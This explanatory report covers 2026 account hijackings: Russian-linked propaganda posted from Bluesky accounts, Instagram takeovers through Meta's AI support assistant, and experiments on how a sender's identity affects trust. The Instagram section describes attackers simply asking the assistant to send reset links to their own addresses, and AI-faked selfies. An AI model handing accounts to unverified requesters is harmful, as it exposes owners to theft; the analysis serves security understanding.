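Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Nathaniel Gleicher, then head of security policy at Meta, said that a known Belarusian hacking group had used hacked accounts to spread anti-Ukraine propaganda, according to Screenshot Media's *A digital war*. Meta identified the group as Ghostwriter.

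### The 2026 takeovers on Bluesky

Ghostwriter's operators mainly targeted people whose positions made them worth embarrassing. By contrast, in April 2026 hijackers began posting from hundreds of Bluesky accounts, most of them belonging to people little known outside their fields.

The operation that researchers blame for this had tried impersonation first. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network known as Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls, copied the identities of moderately well-known people in January and February 2025. They included political candidates and university staff who used X but had not yet joined Bluesky, so readers had no genuine Bluesky profile to compare with the copy. The fake accounts promoted the German political right ahead of that year's federal election. Bluesky introduced verification badges later in 2025, but only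 4,327 accounts had one by the end of the year, according to the company's transparency report (Bluesky, 2026), so readers could infer very little from a missing badge.

A hijacked account doesn't have this weakness, because it is the genuine profile. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, names several of the people affected. One was Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posted. The hijackers posted a video from his account, styled as a news report, that blamed a police shortage in France on the country's support for Ukraine. He learned about the video when the New York Times contacted him, and then deleted it.

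Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, was on holiday on 28 April when Bluesky suspended her account. The hijackers had posted a short video, captioned with a claim that the New York Post had linked the man accused of trying to assassinate Trump at a press dinner that month to Ukraine. Wood told the newspaper she had not looked at Bluesky for several days. Other victims included a pollster in Texas, an anime artist and at least two reporters at the Wall Street Journal.

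The posts came in waves until at least mid-May. Most concerned France, which has led European efforts to support Ukraine, or Armenia, where an election in June could have moved the country further from Russia. An anime artist's expertise would have added little to claims about either country, so any benefit to the hijackers probably came from the account's followers and its history of ordinary posts.

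*Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in Arab News, quotes a post by Bluesky's safety team about how the accounts were taken over. The team said nobody had broken into Bluesky's own systems and that the hijackers had probably used passwords leaked from other services. Most of the accounts were "older and dormant", though some were active. Bluesky has an interest in placing the fault elsewhere, and its team was not certain of the cause. But the explanation fits what the victims described. Many owners discovered the takeover only when Bluesky locked them out, and a leaked password works even if the owner has forgotten the account exists, whereas phishing requires the owner to respond.

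### What AI contributed

The campaign used AI most clearly in its videos. The hijackers posted footage on a Hollywood filmmaker's account that they had altered with AI so that a Canadian police official seemed to criticise the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The post misled viewers about both who had shared it and what the official had said.

Matryoshka has used the same technique widely. In *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026), Maristany de las Casas examined 269 posts that the operation published on X between late June and the start of September 2026, ahead of regional elections in Germany. About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI voiceovers. Some of these opened with a real clip of a celebrity from Cameo, a site where famous people sell personal video greetings, then switched to stock footage while a clone of the celebrity's voice delivered the propaganda. This avoids having to match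 the lips to the words, the hardest part of a convincing fake. The operators could also reuse a clip with a new soundtrack. They used a video of the actor James Marsters first against Ukraine and then in a campaign to divide Germany.

There is much less sign of AI agents. The German posts appeared only from Monday to Friday, between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., which suggests office staff, although a program could be scheduled to post at the same times. The posts also contained mistakes that a careful editor would have caught. One Spanish-language post called Germany's Free Democratic Party the "SvDP", an abbreviation that makes sense only in Russian, so the text had probably been machine-translated. Only seven of the 269 posts were in German, even though most of them imitated German news organisations.

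No public evidence shows that an AI agent helped break into the Bluesky accounts. If the hijackers used leaked passwords, an ordinary script could have tried them.

### The link to Moscow

Researchers at Clemson University linked the takeovers to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company that the United States, the European Union and Britain have sanctioned. They also identified the campaign as part of Matryoshka. The public evidence for the Matryoshka identification is stronger than the evidence for the link to the company.

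Matryoshka posts typically follow a recognisable format: one sentence that introduces a false claim, a video or image with the branding of a real news organisation, and a list of tagged journalists or fact-checkers. The Bluesky posts used the same kind of fabricated news report and covered the same subjects. Julia Smirnova of CeMAS, a Berlin centre that monitors extremism and disinformation, told DW, Germany's international broadcaster, that the operation had been active since September 2023, whereas The Star dates its emergence to 2024. It was still running in November 2026, when The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bots launch disinfo campaign* (2026) described fake reports about secret prisons in Ukraine, some of them in the style of France 24 and Euronews.

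The Social Design Agency's role is harder to establish. Neither The Star nor Arab News gives the evidence that led Clemson to the company. Alethea, a firm that investigates online manipulation, attributes a different operation, Doppelgänger, to the agency and a partner company, Structura, in its report *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026). Doppelgänger copies the websites of real newspapers. Alethea counts Matryoshka as a separate operation, as did heise online's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky* when both began to appear on Bluesky.

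Documents leaked from the Social Design Agency in 2026 suggest that Russian operations researchers have named separately overlap, and that one contractor could run more than one of them. gnidaproject found in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that the files also contained reports from Storm-1516, another operation that spreads false news stories. Sofiya Zakharova, an official in Russia's Presidential Administration, appeared to oversee the whole group of contractors. If she did, the Kremlin is more likely to have directed the Bluesky campaign, though that would not show which office hijacked the accounts.

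The Insider reported that Germany's domestic intelligence agency has linked posts about the country's 2026 regional elections to the Matryoshka network. Linking posts to a network does not identify the people who run it. In September 2026, Maristany de las Casas urged the German authorities to start a formal public attribution process.

### Accounts, posts and views

Reports about the Bluesky campaign contain several numbers that are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

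| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| "A couple of hundred" | Hijacked accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson personally tracked | Arab News |
| Up to "a couple of thousand" | Propaganda posts that Bluesky removed | The Star |
| 4,907 | Accounts that Bluesky removed in 2026, up to late May, for all state-backed influence activity | Arab News |
| 3,619 | Accounts that Bluesky removed in 2025 for suspected influence operations | Bluesky |
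| 50 | Average views per post before removal | Arab News |

The 4,907 accounts include fake ones and accounts from other governments' operations, so the figure is not a count of victims. Most of the accounts that Bluesky removed in 2025 had links to states, probably including Russia, but smaller numbers belonged to other campaigns. A 2026 report by Clemson's Media Forensics Hub covers one of these, an operation with ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that used Bluesky, X and Instagram. Bluesky treated many hijacked accounts differently from fake ones, suspending them until the owner reset the password. It is unclear whether the total includes any of these suspensions.

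The comparison with 2025 is also uncertain. Arab News describes the 2026 removals as roughly double the previous year's pace, but the monthly average more than tripled, from about 300 accounts (3,619 in a year) to almost 1,000 (4,907 in five months). Bluesky may have compared different periods or used a wider count for 2025. According to its transparency report, ordinary spam enforcement probably removed more accounts that the total leaves out. Better detection may also explain some of the increase, since the company built its first dedicated system for finding influence operations in 2025.

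Linvill thought the real number of hijacked accounts was far higher than the couple of hundred he had tracked, and the number of posts supports his view. To produce 2,000 posts, 200 accounts would have had to post ten times each on average, but the victims whose cases became public mostly described a single post. At one or two posts per account, 2,000 posts would take 1,000 to 2,000 accounts. This estimate is rough because some of the posts may have come from fake profiles.

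A similar estimate gives the campaign's reach. Bluesky's average of 50 views already combines the hourly rate and the time live, so only the number of posts is missing:

*2,000 posts × 50 views per post = 100,000 views*

The two figures may not cover the same posts. The first is an upper estimate of removals, and Bluesky did not say which posts went into its average or when it counted the views. An average also hides any single post that did well. The rough total of 100,000 views is still informative. Bluesky had about 42 million users, so that is one view for every 420 of them, and some people will have seen more than one post. Even five times as many posts with the same average would have drawn only half a million views.

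Dormant accounts help explain why the number is so low, because many of their followers may also have stopped using the network. Gilbert's video stayed up until a journalist told him about it, but staying up longer adds few views once a post has dropped out of people's feeds.

### How new the tactic was

Linvill told Agence France-Presse that he had "never seen Russia use hacked accounts at this scale before." Joseph Bodnar of ISD said the takeovers were more sophisticated than what researchers usually see. Bluesky's safety team, however, said that such groups had hijacked accounts on other networks for years, and that only their arrival on Bluesky was new.

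These statements conflict less than they seem to. Linvill was talking about one country and about scale, and he added that hijacked accounts were common in earlier campaigns. Bodnar was comparing the victims with those on X, where he normally saw obscure hijacked accounts with strange profile pictures. Earlier cases support what Bluesky said about the basic method. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Hacked and Hoaxed* reports that an Iran-linked group took over real Twitter accounts to post about Black Lives Matter, and describes the group's messages as crude and their distribution as ineffective. In *How China Built a Twitter Propaganda Machine*, ProPublica found Chinese propaganda in 2020 on accounts that had belonged to a professor in North Carolina and a web designer in Britain, among others. ProPublica could not tell whether the propagandists had hacked the accounts or bought them from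 someone who had.

Sources disagree about how the hijackers selected accounts. Linvill thought the Bluesky campaign looked "more targeted" than earlier ones, and Bodnar also believed that the hijackers wanted people with some standing. But Bluesky described mostly dormant accounts with leaked passwords, which suggests that the hijackers took whatever accounts they could open. Many journalists and academics joined Bluesky after Elon Musk supported Trump in the 2024 election, so even a random choice among neglected accounts would include many of them. Journalists are also more likely to mention a takeover in public, and other journalists are more likely to write about it.

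Both may have happened, if the hijackers tried a large list of passwords and then posted from the most respectable accounts they got into. A researcher could test this by comparing the hijacked accounts with other dormant accounts whose owners had reused a leaked password. If the hijackers were selecting people, journalists and professors would make up a larger share of the hijacked accounts than of the others. Neither Clemson nor Bluesky has published this comparison.

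### The "perception hack" argument

Bodnar said of the campaign that "sophistication isn't impact", and he called Matryoshka a "perception hack". Gleicher had used a similar phrase at Facebook in 2020 for operations that exploit the fear of manipulation. Just before the 2018 US midterm elections, for example, people claiming to speak for a Russian propaganda company boasted that they controlled thousands of fake accounts and could affect the result. Even if they had no working network, the boast might have led frightened voters to distrust the result.

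Matryoshka's methods fit this idea. Its operators tag newsrooms in their posts and email fact-checkers asking them to verify the false claims. A fact-checker who responds may repeat the claim to an audience that would not otherwise have seen it. A journalist may then write that Russia has launched a major attack on an election, and readers may conclude that their country's politics are full of foreign agents. Russian media can also cite the fabricated report as if it came from a Western source.

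The posts' direct reach is weak. On X, Maristany de las Casas watched one Matryoshka post go from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. Another, on a profile with two followers, had 110,200 views and no comments. That is more views than the estimate for the entire Bluesky campaign, but the operators had probably inflated the count, because real readers don't arrive this way. According to the European Broadcasting Union, Smirnova told DW that the German videos' reach was mostly inauthentic.

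Leaked files show that propagandists presented fact-checks to the people paying them as proof that the propaganda was working. In *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, Lyndell (2026) used hacked correspondence to show that staff at the Social Design Agency had collected a folder of publications about their work for the Presidential Administration. It held reposts of a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, owned a yacht, and articles debunking it. The Storm-1516 reports that gnidaproject examined emphasized debunks and how many people they had reached.

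That is good evidence about incentives, but contractors who want to keep their contracts will count anything that looks like attention. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes an internal report from the same leak, which included an unverified estimate that a fake story about a luxury flat in Dubai could have reached 86 million views. The same report listed 19 paid distributors as responsible for just over 10 million. None of these files concerns the Bluesky takeovers, and most come from operations that researchers distinguish from Matryoshka.

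The successful fakes spread because people with large audiences believed them or found them useful. Two posts that presented the Dubai story as true, one from a British politician and one from an anonymous X account, drew about 3.5 million views in total. American politicians repeated the story about the yacht. In Linvill's view, Matryoshka's own greatest success was a set of invented news reports in 2025 which claimed that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Millions of people saw them, and Musk was among those who shared them. Fact-checks came later and may have added some readers, but they did not make the stories popular.

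Linvill's explanation may therefore describe the operation better than Bodnar's. The Star reports that Linvill thought a few lucky successes would make the effort worthwhile. If so, the Bluesky posts were low-effort attempts that failed, and the press coverage was a lesser benefit. The two explanations are hard to separate because an operation can count as an ordinary success if it finds a large audience and as a perception hack even if it finds almost none. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether coverage of Russian operations makes people more fearful or less trusting of news, and whether that effect is larger than the effect of the posts.

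Nobody has measured either for the Bluesky campaign. The New York Times and Agence France-Presse distributed their reports around the world, so more people probably read about the takeovers than saw the posts. But those readers learned that Russia had hijacked some accounts, and the reports mentioned the claims about French police or Armenian politics only briefly, as examples of falsehoods. If the coverage helped the Kremlin, it was by making Russian propagandists look capable.

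Maristany de las Casas says that researchers who expose Matryoshka can teach people to recognise its methods, but can also spread its stories and show its funders that it still matters. Hijacked accounts give researchers another reason to publish, because the owner of a dormant account may not otherwise learn that it was stolen.

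## The 2026 Instagram takeovers through Meta's AI support assistant

The Bluesky hijackers probably needed a leaked password for every account they used. In spring 2026, other hijackers took over Instagram accounts without knowing any passwords, because Instagram's recovery system sent them links to set new ones. The most important AI system in these takeovers was an assistant that Meta, Instagram's owner, had built to help locked-out users. The hijackers asked for the links by chatting with it.

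### From launch to disclosure

Meta launched the assistant worldwide in March 2026, promising help at any hour, usually in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could take actions, including resetting passwords, so a mistake could give away an account, whereas a chatbot that only explains how to reset a password can at most mislead people. Most of these actions were at first available only on Facebook, but Meta had begun using the assistant to help some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in to Instagram.

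The breach began on 17 April, Meta discovered it on 31 May, and it affected 20,225 people, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta described the cause in letters to state attorneys general dated 5 June. There were 37 affected users in Nebraska, according to Meta's letter to that state, *Incident Notification* (2026), and 30 in Maine, according to the Maine listing. In each state, that is about two for every 100,000 residents. At the same rate, roughly 7,000 people would have been affected across the United States, so most of the victims were probably abroad or concentrated in other states.

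Hackers may have known about the weakness before 17 April. MacRumors (2026) cites a report that they had been aware of it since March. The New York Times has given two dates for the discovery. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* summarises a version of the newspaper's story that gives March, but *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) gives May. May is too late if Meta's filing is right. Because Meta has the login records, 17 April is the best available date for the first takeovers.

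Meta does not explain in its letter how it found out about the breach. Instructions were spreading on the messaging app Telegram the same day, so Meta may have learned of it from the publicity, after its own monitoring had missed it for more than six weeks.

### A gullible chatbot or a missing check

A website normally emails a password reset link only to the address it already holds for the account. Meta's recovery system let the person asking for help supply an address and did not properly check that it belonged to the account. When a stranger supplied their own address, the system sent the link there instead of refusing the request, and the stranger could then choose a new password.

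Any other checks were weak. According to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), the system seemed to rely on the user's location, which people can disguise. In some cases it also asked for a selfie, but MacRumors reported that hijackers used AI to get past that check. This is the only point at which AI reportedly helped the attackers get in.

Reporters and Meta explained the failure differently. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, which broke the story, described hackers asking a chatbot for other people's accounts and getting them. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, said the hackers had "repeatedly tricked" the chatbot. In its letter, Meta said the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path", meaning another part of the software. Andy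 Stone, a Meta spokesperson, told the New York Times that back-end checks had failed and that "it wasn't due to the AI agent itself".

These explanations require different fixes. If the assistant was too easily deceived, Meta needs a model that is better at detecting deception. If a check was missing, Meta needs ordinary code that compares the two addresses and refuses to send the link when they differ, regardless of the model's output.

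The hackers' videos show a request and its result, but not which part of Meta's software should have refused. The simplicity of the request is a better clue. People who trick AI models often need an elaborate story or hidden instructions, but here a plain request was apparently enough. In the post *1st June 2026*, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, thought it hardly qualified as that kind of attack. If almost any request worked, the missing check is the more likely cause. Meta could test this by looking at whether the assistant ever refused such requests and whether the wording made a difference.

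Meta's explanation also deserves some weight because a company takes a legal risk if it misleads an attorney general. But Meta had a commercial reason to present the bug as separate from the AI. Isaac and Tan reported that, in the same week as the letters, Meta introduced an AI agent that other businesses could use for customer service.

Even if Meta is right about the bug, it chose to let a conversation lead directly to a new password. Willison argued that nobody should connect a support bot to other systems in a way that lets it hand over an account in one go. A company that gives a model this power has to assume that impostors will sometimes fool it.

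A better model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it could not eliminate them, because an owner who has lost access to an old email account and a thief trying to steal the Instagram account can type the same words. Ian Goldin, a researcher at the security group Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff, and as vulnerable to persuasion.

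A permission check outside the model does not depend on how convincing a request sounds, but it has to cover every relevant action. Krebs on Security described the assistant adding a new address to the account, while Meta described a link going to an address that was not on the account. If an assistant can change the address on file, checking that a link goes to that address won't stop a thief, who can have the assistant change the address first.

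A strict check would also turn away some genuine owners. People who no longer control their old email address are among those who most need a recovery service, and they would have to prove their identity another way. Meta told the New York Times that its automated agents had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts by 30% in a year, so taking away the agents' powers could leave more victims locked out. The figure is hard to weigh against the breach because Meta gave neither the number of recoveries nor the share that went to the wrong person.

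The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* argued that a human support agent would have verified the caller's identity. Many would have, but callers deceived Twitter's staff in 2020, and a forged identity card was enough at the phone shop in the SEC case. The clearer difference is scale, because an automated system can repeat one mistake around the clock for anyone who discovers it, as Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) pointed out. The takeovers averaged about 460 a day (20,225 accounts over 44 days), although they increased once the method became public.

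### Whether two-factor authentication protected accounts

According to Meta's letter, someone who reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Krebs on Security reported that the hackers who published a video of the method said the same. Their statement is useful evidence because people advertising an attack have little reason to invent a limit on it. On 10 June, Engadget corrected its story to say that hackers had sent resets to accounts with two-factor authentication but had not got into them.

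Other reports contradict this. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* said the method bypassed two-factor authentication. Its main example was Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for examining the code of popular apps, who said she lost a secondary account that had two-factor authentication turned on. Wong also said somebody had changed the password on her primary account. CPO Magazine quotes Wong describing reset attempts and repeated logouts from the Instagram app.

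The trouble with the primary account fits Meta's explanation, because a reset can change the password and log the owner out even if the attacker never gets past the second login step. The loss of the secondary account does not fit, unless the hijacker used another route or that step was not working on the account. Nobody has published the login records that would show which happened.

Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so its total of 20,225 cannot show whether hijackers also got into protected accounts. Meta calls the total an upper bound, because some of the people who used the tool to reset a password and log in may have been the real owners.

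The internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe give a larger number, about 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000. The article does not explain what happened with the other 14,000. One guess is that the hackers reset the passwords but could not log in, in many cases perhaps because of two-factor authentication.

The evidence suggests that two-factor authentication stopped nearly all of these attacks, with Wong's account as a possible exception. Krebs on Security noted that even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have been enough. Two-factor authentication would no longer protect accounts if a support system could also turn it off, as X's staff did for the SEC.

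### Whether the attack still worked after the fix

Stone announced on Monday 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue. The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels that had shared the method claimed it still worked, according to The Next Web. Android Authority reported that some claimed Meta had only removed a button from the app, and that scripts could still reach the assistant behind it. Wong said both incidents described above happened after Meta's announcement.

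Meta gives a different account in its letter: on 31 May it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from the live service and cancelled every reset link that the fault had produced. But Meta also says it will fix the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool. On 5 June, then, the company had shut off the route but had not finished repairing the check. Hackers who noticed that the fault was still in the code could have believed, or told customers, that they could still exploit it.

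The victims' reports are also hard to date, because someone who discovered a takeover on Tuesday may have lost the account the previous Saturday. Meta was sending password-reset notices and security questions at the same time, which some users could have mistaken for a new attack. People selling stolen usernames had a commercial reason to say that their supply would continue. There is no public proof that the original method still worked after 31 May, though a few later takeovers could still have happened through a route that Meta had missed.

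### Propaganda and stolen usernames

The best-known hijacked account was one from Barack Obama's time in the White House that had been inactive since 2017. Hijackers used it to mock Donald Trump and to announce that the White House was "under Shiite control". It is uncertain how they got in. Meta confirmed the hack but disputed that it had happened through the support assistant, according to The Next Web. The version of the New York Times story that GigaLaw summarised included Obama's account among the 34,000. Isaac and Tan's later text still discusses the account but leaves it out of the list of examples.

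The link to the assistant is stronger for the account of John Bentivegna, the highest-ranking enlisted member of the US Space Force, because the internal Meta documents include an official from that service. The account had just over 1,000 followers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Space Force Instagram account hijacked with Iranian propaganda* (2026). On the evening of 31 May, while the United States and Iran were negotiating an end to their war, hijackers used it to post pro-Iran material. One post combined a voiceover from "Hanoi Hannah", who broadcast propaganda to American troops in Vietnam, with a warning to soldiers to stay away from the Middle East. Another showed Ali Larijani, an Iranian security official killed in an Israeli airstrike that March. The posts were gone by early the next day.

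Few followers could have thought that Bentivegna or Obama's office had written these messages. As with the altered Ukrinform profile, the hijackers seem to have wanted people to notice the takeover itself. News coverage probably reached far more people than the posts on Bentivegna's small account.

Many other hijackers wanted the usernames. Short names, common first names and country names sell for high prices because only one account can hold each one. The 2020 Twitter hackers also began by trading usernames. Isaac and Tan reported that hijackers took and changed the usernames of more than 3,500 of the affected accounts. The Telegram account that published the video claimed that its stolen names were worth more than half a million dollars, but this was a seller's estimate, not a record of sales. A researcher quoted by MacRumors said that channels selling Instagram services had made a lot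 of money from the method. SecurityWeek also mentioned reports that hackers had sold well-known accounts.

A buyer who only wants an account's name has no use for the owner's reputation or followers. Hijackers seized far more accounts in this breach than in the Bluesky campaign, but there is no sign that they produced nearly as much propaganda per account. What happened to most of the 20,225 accounts is unknown. Some hijackers may have read private messages, and Meta says it does not know what personal information, if any, they saw.

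### Who was responsible

A pro-Iran Telegram account claimed the Obama and Space Force hacks and published screenshots of the altered pages. Anyone who saw the posts in time could have taken those screenshots. The video is better evidence that the group knew the method, but many other people also knew it by then. The Washington Examiner called the hackers "regime-aligned" without giving evidence of a connection to Iran's government. Several of the Space Force posts had Arabic captions, but Iran's main language is Persian, so the author could have been a supporter in another country. Meta and the Space Force did not name a culprit in their public statements.

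The breach as a whole may have no single culprit. The method spread between Telegram channels, so people who had never met could have used it for different purposes. The group that posted propaganda may also have sold usernames, as it claimed. Identifying who was behind the Space Force posts would not show who took the thousands of other accounts.

### What Meta changed

Besides disabling the tool, Meta put every potentially affected account behind a security check and told users to reset their passwords. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date for formal notices to victims, almost three weeks after the discovery, although Instagram had already warned some users. Meta did not offer victims identity-theft protection.

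Meta's letter also promised a "comprehensive review" of similar recovery systems across its platforms, but gave no date for relaunching the tool. Internal documents described by Isaac and Tan show that Meta decided to pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password, and to keep all other products running. This is reasonable if the bug affected only that experiment, but if other assistants could also change who controls an account, Meta was leaving them on before it had finished checking them.

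As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a lawsuit or official inquiry over the breach.

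## Experiments on whether a trusted sender makes a message more effective

People who hijack an account for its reputation assume that others are more likely to believe a message, or act on it, because of who seems to have sent it. Real hijackings don't show whether this is true, because nobody knows how many investors would have sold shares if an unknown account had reported explosions at the White House. Researchers can test the assumption by giving two groups the same message and changing only the sender. A friend's name had a large effect in a phishing experiment, but the publisher's name had a small effect or none in most experiments on news.

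### Emails that seemed to come from a friend

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues at Indiana University sent phishing emails to the university's students, with the approval of its ethics board. *Social Phishing* (2005, published in a journal in 2007) describes how they collected lists of friends from public pages on social networks and picked out students aged 18 to 24. They emailed some of these students in the name of a friend, and sent others the same message from an invented stranger with a university email address. The message linked to a site that asked for the student's university password, although its web address clearly did not belong to the university. The researchers checked each password against the university's login system without storing it.

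Of the 487 students who received a message that appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of the 94 (16%) who received one from a stranger. The second group was small, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 23%, still far below the rate for friends' messages.

Few studies of trust measure behaviour this directly. The students were reading their ordinary email, did not know about the experiment and gave away real passwords. About 70% of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours, so a warning the next morning would have been too late for most victims.

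The 72% figure is a poor guide to how many people would respond today. The researchers deliberately chose students who had made a lot of information about themselves public, and few people in 2005 understood how easily someone could forge a sender's name. Many students were convinced that the researchers had hacked into email accounts, when they had only impersonated the friends. Recipients who asked a friend about the strange email reached the real friend, who knew nothing about it. A hijacker who controlled the friend's account could have answered instead and reassured the student, so a takeover might succeed more often than impersonation.

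Because of a programming error, another 260 students received what looked like a forwarded copy of an email they had written themselves. They had never written it, which should have made them suspicious, but 139 of them (53%) entered their passwords. The researchers did not treat this as a proper result, and these students had more online friends than most, which makes them hard to compare with the others.

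People can also trust a sender because of rank, without any personal tie. Jagatic and colleagues cite a study at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link about their grades in a message from a fictitious colonel. That figure is not comparable to the 72% who entered a password, because following a link is a smaller step.

Real hijackings also spread between people who know each other. *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Benko, Margolis and colleagues, 2014) is a Google study of criminals who work through stolen accounts by hand. Slate (2014) reported its finding that a hijacking victim's email contacts were 36 times as likely as randomly chosen users to have their own accounts hijacked. The figure fits the Indiana result, but it does not show that each message was more persuasive. Hijackers may write to a victim's contacts more often than to strangers, and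 friends tend to use the same websites, as Thomas and colleagues warned about similar figures from Twitter.

### Publishers' names on headlines

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*, found that a publisher's name made no difference on average. They showed 562 Americans 24 real headlines in the style of Facebook posts, half of them true and half false. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw its web address in small grey text, and some saw a large logo as well. The three groups rated the headlines' accuracy similarly and were about equally willing to share them. A second experiment, with 1,845 people, compared only the grey text and the logo, and again found no difference.

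Traberg, Harjani and colleagues (2024), in *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, found that naming a news outlet had a small effect. Among 10,541 participants, those who saw false headlines under the names of real news outlets rated them 3.57 for reliability on average, compared with 3.35 for those who saw no outlet. A random participant from the first group would give a higher rating than a random participant from the second about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Among participants with a clear political leaning, the names of outlets that shared their politics raised the rating, while names from the other side barely changed it.

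The same researchers found a much larger effect with invented outlets. They showed 790 people a short description of an outlet and a dial indicating its credibility, then asked them to rate false headlines from it. The average rating was 3.94 for outlets described as credible and 2.43 for the others. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one told that the outlet was credible would give the higher rating about 86% of the time. But this experiment compared good reputations with bad ones, whereas the first compared a name with no name. Participants had also just read how far to trust the source, a reminder people don't get when scrolling through a feed.

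*Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword* (Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of putting false claims under the name of an organisation that never made them, as hijackers do. In May and June 2023, the researchers showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mocked-up message about climate change or voter identification. The message was either true or false, and it either named no source or carried the logo and web address of BBC News. Participants rated it from 0 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true").

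| Average rating | No source | BBC News |
|---|---|---|
| True message | 1.84 | 2.01 |
| False message | 1.65 | 1.89 |

The BBC's name raised the false message's rating by about a quarter of a point, to the level of a true message with no named source. Across true and false messages together, the name also made people more likely to say they would stay silent and less likely to say they would ask the sender for more information. In a group chat, that would leave a false claim unchallenged. There was no clear effect on whether people would forward the message.

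These are modest changes. A rating of 2 meant "not sure", so the average participant still slightly doubted the false message from the BBC. The presence of the name accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. Vaccari and colleagues stress that participants responded to false BBC messages much as they did to true ones, but a small gap remained, and judging by their figures, it only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A larger study might find that people can still tell them apart a little.

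Vaccari and colleagues also describe two earlier WhatsApp experiments with conflicting results. In Colombia and Mexico, a link to the outlet that had published a false story made people more likely to believe and share the story. In Hong Kong, naming the source of a story about the police made no difference across the whole sample but did affect one political camp.

### When the source tells readers something new

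Much of the disagreement makes sense if a publisher's name matters only when it conflicts with the headline. Dias and colleagues asked one group of people how much they trusted various publishers, and compared their answers with how accurate another group had found the headlines without seeing who published them. The two matched closely, with a correlation of 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In a broader set of 600 headlines from 60 outlets, the correlation was weaker but still substantial, at 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another. Trusted outlets mostly published headlines that sounded true anyway, so their names gave readers little extra information.

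A final experiment with 2,007 people examined the exceptions. Naming the publisher changed belief mainly when people's trust in it didn't match how plausible the headline seemed. Naming a trusted publisher raised belief in implausible headlines, and naming a distrusted one lowered belief in plausible headlines.

Chance could explain part of this. The researchers used the ratings of headlines shown without a publisher both to decide which headlines were implausible and to calculate how much adding the name helped. A headline rated unusually low by luck would therefore seem to improve once it had a name. But luck alone would have produced the same pattern for trusted and distrusted publishers, and the patterns differed.

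A hijacker can make an implausible claim appear to come from a trusted source, a combination that is rare in ordinary news. Dias and colleagues found few such headlines, so their average result is weak evidence about hijacked accounts, and the exceptions are more informative. Vaccari and colleagues make the related criticism that the outlets in the earlier study had really published the headlines, which makes it hard to separate trust in the outlet from the content of its stories. Even the exceptions are limited evidence, because a mainstream newspaper is unlikely to print an outlandish headline. The experiment therefore does not show how implausible a claim people will believe from a trusted source.

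A sender's name may also matter more when readers cannot judge the claim themselves. *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 people how much they trusted medical statements before and after seeing them in a post on X. Adding "Dr." or "MD" to the sender's name made the posts significantly more credible, but a link to a scientific source made no significant difference.

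The researchers expressed the effect as a weight, *w*, that readers give to the sender:

*new opinion = (1 − w) × old opinion + w × sender's opinion*

Opinions run from 0 (no trust in the statement) to 1 (full trust), and the sender's opinion is 1. Readers gave the sender's opinion an average weight of 0.183 if the sender had a title and 0.003 if not. A reader who started at 0.54, the average in the experiment, would move to about 0.62 after a post from a "Dr." and would hardly move after a post from someone without a title. The sample was small and most participants were in their twenties, so the exact weights are uncertain.

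An impersonator can get this advantage without hijacking an account, because anyone can type "Dr." into a display name. The same researchers simulated a social network with malicious accounts and found that preventing those accounts from posing as experts mattered more than reducing their number. But verifying titles would not stop someone who took over a real doctor's account.

If this reasoning is right, a hijacked account should make the most difference when the claim is surprising but the owner would be among the first to know it. The false posts from the Associated Press and the SEC fit this description, but a story about French police on an American economist's account did not. None of these experiments tested the prediction directly, which would require varying both how surprising the claim was and whether it fell within the sender's field. Li and colleagues came closest by comparing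 medical posts from people whose profiles showed relevant or irrelevant backgrounds. They found no significant difference, but they had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate one.

### The person who shares a story

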